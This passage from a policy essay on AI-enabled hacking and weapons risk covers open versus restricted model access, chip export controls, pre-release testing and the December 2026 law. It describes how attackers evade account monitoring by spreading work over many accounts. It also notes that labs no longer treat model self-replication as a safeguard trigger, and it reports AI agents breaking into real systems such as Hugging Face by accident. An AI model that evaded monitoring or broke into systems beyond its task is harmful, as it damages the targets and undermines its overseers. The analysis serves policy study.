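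VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of those 442 flaws, and doubts that the rest were very dangerous. That may be right, since attackers only ever use a small share of published flaws. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed flaws before attackers found them.

The quality of the reports varies a lot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives results from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program. He had gone through 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine still awaited a verdict. Outside firms had not checked these reports first, so the results don't contradict the 94 per cent. They do show how much checking such reports need, and Anthropic has now sent nearly 5,000 unchecked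 reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

Other people are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November, though some may be flaws that Anthropic recorded twice. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirms that rediscovery is becoming more common. The company used to give maintainers 90 days before it published a flaw, assuming nobody else would find it first. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update.

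This is not only Anthropic's doing. Epoch AI looked at 21 large software makers and projects, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, and found a spike in the flaws they disclosed in 2026. It thinks the rise is almost certainly due in part to flaws becoming easier to find, though other causes may have contributed.

Frontier models have therefore made both sides much better at finding flaws. Firefox, which has paid staff and automatic updates, seems to fit the middle column of the table. Open-source software that depends on volunteers seems closer to the last column, at least for now.

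### The case for giving everyone access

The many-hands calculation also applies to defenders. If a thousand people look at a program and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. People who would report the flaw far outnumber people who would use it to kill, and a single report can lead to a fix that protects everyone who installs it. Restricting a model denies it to many of these helpers but may not stop attackers, who can steal it or wait for a similar one.

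Project Glasswing's roughly 200 members are also a tiny fraction of the organisations that need protection. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it had trained specifically to find software flaws. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that the company wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have such tools, rather than leave a few closed-model companies in control of them. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't have to send a list of its weaknesses to an AI company, and nobody else can switch that copy off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June.

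Concentrated control is itself dangerous. The sole holder of the best hacking model could read rivals' plans, spy on opponents or blackmail officials, and the victims would have no comparable tool to detect it. A company that starts with good intentions may later change owners or be taken over by a government. Any gatekeeper has some chance each year of misusing the capability, and has far more resources than a lone terrorist, though advocates of restriction tend to imagine a responsible one.

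The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a recipient's email system is better placed to stop fraud than the model that wrote the email. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's email system can check who sent the message and where its links lead. They favour resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from harm whatever its source. In their view, trying to prevent the spread of AI would require harsh enforcement, probably fail, and leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose mistakes would affect the whole world.

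Resilience also helps against threats that have nothing to do with AI. A hospital that can match blood while its computers are down will cope better with a criminal attack, a flood or a faulty update. By contrast, a government's effort to restrict a model achieves little if the model leaks anyway.

### Why wide access may still be a mistake

Most defenders can use a model without having its weights, because a developer can verify security teams and let them do things it blocks for everyone else. This weakens the argument that defenders need open-weight models. However, defenders then depend on the developer's judgement, and a small hospital may not have the time or staff to apply for access.

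Building resilience also takes time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers take about that long on average to fix one serious flaw. AISI put the lag between closed and open-weight models at four to seven months for hacking. That gives defenders longer, but only if they can use the closed models during those months and somebody is available to write the fixes.

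According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's release of the model supported both sides of the debate. Z.ai showed that the maker of an open-weight model could test it and warn defenders before releasing it. But the company's filters and monitoring worked only until it released the weights. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells closed models, responded within days by warning about open-weight models that hack nearly as well as the best closed ones.

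Caution also has an advantage that does not depend on anyone's motives, because a developer can publish a restricted model later but cannot take back a published one. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, therefore proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness as evidence of safety accumulates. It accepts that open-weight models probably bring large benefits, though it has to infer the size of those benefits from studies of open science and open-source software. The Federation of American Scientists similarly recommends delaying wide access to capabilities that favour attackers while helping defenders adopt AI, and warns against using resilience as an excuse for ignoring preventable risks.

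The replies are strongest for threats that society is least able to withstand. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor's email filter has no close counterpart for a virus that is already spreading. Giving defenders early access to AI that finds software flaws, then widening access, seems reasonable, provided that fixes start to keep up. With advice that would help a trained biologist make a dangerous disease, the additional defenders would gain much less from wide access, and a single successful attack could do far more harm. But one general model may have both abilities, so a developer that publishes its weights to help security teams also releases the biological knowledge, unless it removed that knowledge during training.

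Evidence could help resolve some of this disagreement. The case for wide access would be stronger if maintainers began fixing most serious flaws within 30 days even as the number of reports kept rising, or if break-ins did not increase after open-weight models matched those that Glasswing partners used in 2026. Researchers could also give a capable open-weight model to randomly chosen small organisations and test whether they suffer fewer break-ins than those not chosen.

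Attacks that used known but unfixed flaws would be evidence against wide access, especially if the attackers ran a downloaded model. So would a laboratory trial in which AI greatly helped people with some training in biology. The data series Hanson asked for would also be evidence against it if it showed small groups doing more damage each decade. An early test will begin in January, when Anthropic shortens its deadlines and starts publishing serious flaws about a month after reporting them, in many cases whether or not anyone has written a fix.

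## Which controls still work once a dangerous model exists?

Governments and developers can act before anyone trains a model, before its release, while people use it, and after its weights have spread. They have fewer options at each stage. Once anyone can download a model, nobody can control it, so the remaining controls have to restrict what else an attacker needs or protect the potential targets.

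### Before training: who gets the chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the best ones to China. Officials can refuse the licence, which makes it harder for Chinese companies and the Chinese military to train their own models.

American policy has loosened and tightened since then. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, an advanced chip but not its best. Over the next six months, the government approved sales of 879,000 H200s and similar chips from the American company AMD, out of 3.4 million requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that in July an official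 described shipments as very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them over the internet from data centres in countries such as Singapore. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The limit on computing power equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

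By a rough calculation, 750 H100 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which some American laws begin to apply. This assumes that each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, which gives 3 × 10¹⁷ a second for all 750. But the same chips could train a smaller model in seven or eight months. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters, trained on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models, would need about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could also run about 75 copies of the 744-billion-parameter model discussed earlier.

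The limit therefore stops a company from training a frontier model on rented chips, but not from training a small model or running a large one. Chip controls do even less against a terrorist group, which needs only one copy of a model that someone else trained.

### What smugglers have got through

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers, and two other men with conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China (WTOP News, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). The men allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million worth went on to China. The FBI says they forged documents and set up fake equipment for auditors to count. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its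 rules.

If each chip cost about $40,000 including its share of the server (a rough assumption), $510 million would buy nearly 13,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, a buyer with all of them in one place could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in seven or eight months. But 13,000 chips is less than 0.5 per cent of the 3.4 million that companies asked to sell legally to China in six months. Smuggling on this scale could supply one ambitious project but not meet a whole country's demand.

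Prosecutors have brought smaller cases too. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes charges against four people over hundreds of Nvidia chips that allegedly passed through a front company, Janford Realtor. Nvidia told Maruccia that building a data centre from smuggled chips would be extremely difficult because it does not support or repair restricted products. The claim is probably true of very large data centres, but Nvidia earns more when export rules are looser.

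Some routes begin with a legal purchase. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Enforcement is also slow. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that the government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company, in late November. By then, investigators had spent more than two years examining whether it had diverted chips to China, long enough for developers to replace their leading models several times.

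Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators caught, so nobody knows the total. The controls have probably made large training projects in China slower and more expensive, but Chinese companies have still trained open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

### Testing before release

Testing a model before release lets its developer find out what it can do while there is still time to delay the release or add safeguards. In the United States, such testing is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, according to Pillsbury, another law firm.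 Much of the testing is likely to fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already has voluntary agreements with major developers to look for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests but not to build difficult new ones. AISI needed five months to prepare Zero Energy, the simulated company that the Astra models broke into. Testers can also underestimate a model if attackers later build better software around it, as the Toronto team did for its worm.

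Testing helps most when the developer is willing to act on a bad result. It doesn't stop a developer from skipping the tests or publishing the model anyway.

### Why replication no longer triggers safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a policy that links safeguards to what a model can do. Air and colleagues, who ran the Palisade experiment, point out that both companies have stopped using self-replication as a trigger for those safeguards.

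Anthropic and OpenAI have both relaxed their policies on models that can replicate autonomously. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for such models. The 2024 version made replication a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would get more tests while the company prepared stronger safeguards, but would not automatically need them. The February 2026 version left replication out of its ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework counted replication as part of "model autonomy", one of the dangers that could block a release. In April 2025, the company moved it to a list of research topics, which do not block releases.

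OpenAI says it tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new, measurable, and either very sudden or impossible to undo. It judged that replication did not yet meet these criteria. It also defined the research topic to exclude replication that relies on skills it already tracks, such as hacking. Anthropic has shifted its attention to other forms of autonomy, especially whether a model can automate AI research.

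This makes some sense. A copy of a model does harm only through its actions, and a model that can break into well-defended networks will trigger OpenAI's cyber safeguards anyway, as GPT-6 Astra did.

In Palisade's results, most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was in moving and starting the model, which a hacking test does not measure. A company whose policy tracks only hacking could therefore miss the improvement that makes spreading possible. I think replication should at least trigger tighter limits on what an agent can reach during testing, since models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have already got into real systems by accident. However, no threshold at either company would have affected Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba published.

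### Restricted access and monitoring

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing. OpenAI lets many more people use GPT-6 Astra but restricts the tasks they can use it for, and only a few testers can use its full hacking abilities.

Limiting who can use the model is safer than limiting what it will do, because outsiders never get the chance to look for a way around the filters. But it excludes most of the hospitals and small companies that could use the model to find their own security flaws. Limiting tasks instead serves more of them, though the filters then have to withstand a huge number of users trying to get around them and separate attackers from defenders who make the same requests. Neither approach stops misuse by an approved customer's employee or by a criminal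 who steals that employee's login.

Monitoring accounts can catch some of these people, particularly those who need the model for a long time. If software has a 2 per cent chance of spotting an attacker in any one session, independently of the others, it has about an 87 per cent chance of catching someone who needs 100 sessions. An intrusion that requires thousands of requests is therefore easier to detect than a request for advice on one step of a plan.

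Attackers can spread their work over many accounts, so that closing one does little to stop them. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude through accounts that averaged only about 670 exchanges each. To detect this, a company has to link the accounts, for example through shared payment details or similar questions. Monitoring can also detect an attack too late. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 had already got into several organisations when Anthropic stopped them.

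Restricted access and monitoring depend on the developer holding the only copy of the weights. The identity checks, filters and logs run on the developer's servers, so someone with a stolen copy can use the model without an account that the developer could close, and without anyone seeing their requests.

These controls also lose much of their value when somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network about three months after Mythos Preview first did, though less reliably. Restricting Mythos still limits access to whatever it does better than K3. But for tasks both models can do, an attacker can avoid Anthropic's checks by downloading K3.

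### After the weights have spread

Websites can remove a dangerous model after its release, which keeps it from casual users but not from anyone who knows where to find another copy. Companies that rent out processors can check their customers, but this helps only against models too large to run on a home computer. A person who needs ten data-centre processors will probably have to rent them, leaving a name and a payment record.

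Other controls work even if no one knows which model the attacker used. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order, and an internet provider can quarantine an infected device. A software update that fixes a flaw stops both people and AI agents from exploiting it. The police can also arrest attackers, and according to Holland & Knight, the June order directs the attorney general to prioritize crimes in which people use AI to break into computers. But the threat of prison does little to deter foreign spies, and a worm can keep spreading after its maker is arrested.

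### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has binding rules for powerful general-purpose models, while the United States relies on state laws, such as the one in Illinois, and voluntary commitments, such as the accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it requires that bears on weapons or weights |
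|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines for general-purpose models possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and how they secure unreleased weights. They must report critical incidents to the state |
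| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar published plans, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's audit law | Enacted | Safety audits |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, try to prevent unintended hacking, and use outside auditors |
| US-China incident channel | Agreed in September, details unsettled | The two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents |

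The EU has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A recall would work for a model on the developer's servers, but not for copies that people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts AI systems made solely for military or national security purposes, so it does not cover the drones and targeting systems described earlier.

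The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause serious harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the calculation above, training a model like Qwen3.6-27B would take about 5.8 × 10²⁴. The 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 8.6 × 10²⁴, although later training adds to this. Some of the open-weight models discussed here may therefore be below the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, but only after someone shows that it is dangerous enough.

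California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which excludes even more models. Their laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. Outsiders can then check whether a company follows its plan, but the plan itself may be weak. The outside audits in Illinois could help more if the auditors are competent and companies don't choose the ones most likely to approve. California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

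Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the White House accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore pass a different test. None of the Chinese companies that publish leading open-weight models signed the accord.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors are rewriting it to let stronger state laws survive. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists compulsory "kill switches" among ideas with bipartisan support. A developer could use a kill switch to shut down the copies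 on its own servers, but anyone with a downloaded copy could run it without the switch.

The federal government can do more than issue voluntary orders like the one in early June. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it has given up one way of controlling weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the November chip rule formally removed the Biden administration's export classification for model weights. That classification never covered published weights, so it would not have stopped an open release.

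### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The channel between the United States and China is meant to prevent misunderstandings. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government could assure the other that an AI agent's break-in was not a deliberate attack. An unintended break-in could easily happen, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI knew about it. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. It is unclear whether a stolen model would count as an incident.

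Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that before the meeting Bessent expected the two countries to share methods of testing models before release. Neither the reported agreements nor the sharing Bessent expected would limit what either country may build or publish.

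### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium and proposes that states treat AI much as they treat weapons of mass destruction. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, it recommends that governments track advanced chips, guard model weights and make AI companies block malicious users. It suggests that chips could report their own location, so that officials would notice if a shipment for Malaysia turned up somewhere else.

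Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for great powers. They expect that a country with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other country. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expects sabotage may decide not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

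The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then secretly damage its training runs or steal its weights. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as a 1972 treaty limited missile defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other.

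Hendrycks and colleagues reject two alternatives to their proposal. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because nobody could verify it, and that a single American project to build superintelligence would provoke China into attacking it. Verification is also a problem for their own proposal, because a state cannot decide when to sabotage a project without knowing how far it has got. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, called this an observability problem in 2025. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but they may not detect a better training method. A state may therefore underestimate its rival and act too late, or attack an ordinary commercial service because it thinks the rival is further ahead than it is.

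They answer that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that spying on AI companies is easy. At most companies, they say, it would take only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program. This is plausible, and spies probably would learn a lot. But they might not learn which experiment was about to work, since a company's own researchers often don't know either.

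Escalation is the more serious objection. Under nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, so neither side has to strike while the peace holds. MAIM requires a country to attack a rival that has not attacked anyone, because of what the rival's project might become. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned how far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A government whose data centre has just been bombed may not believe that the attacker only wanted to stop a training run, especially if both countries have nuclear weapons. It might also blame a rival for damage caused by an escaped agent. Agreeing on the steps in advance would reduce this danger, but each side would still have to believe the other's account of what it was doing.

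Sabotage also cannot undo the spread of weights. Bombing the data centre that trained Qwen3.6-27B would not affect the copies on other people's computers, and most of the people who hold them have no project that a state could threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues leave this danger to their other measures, which depend on developers keeping weights secret, but Chinese companies and some American ones publish theirs. A state could threaten a rival to stop it from publishing its next model, but the threat would have to work before the first upload.
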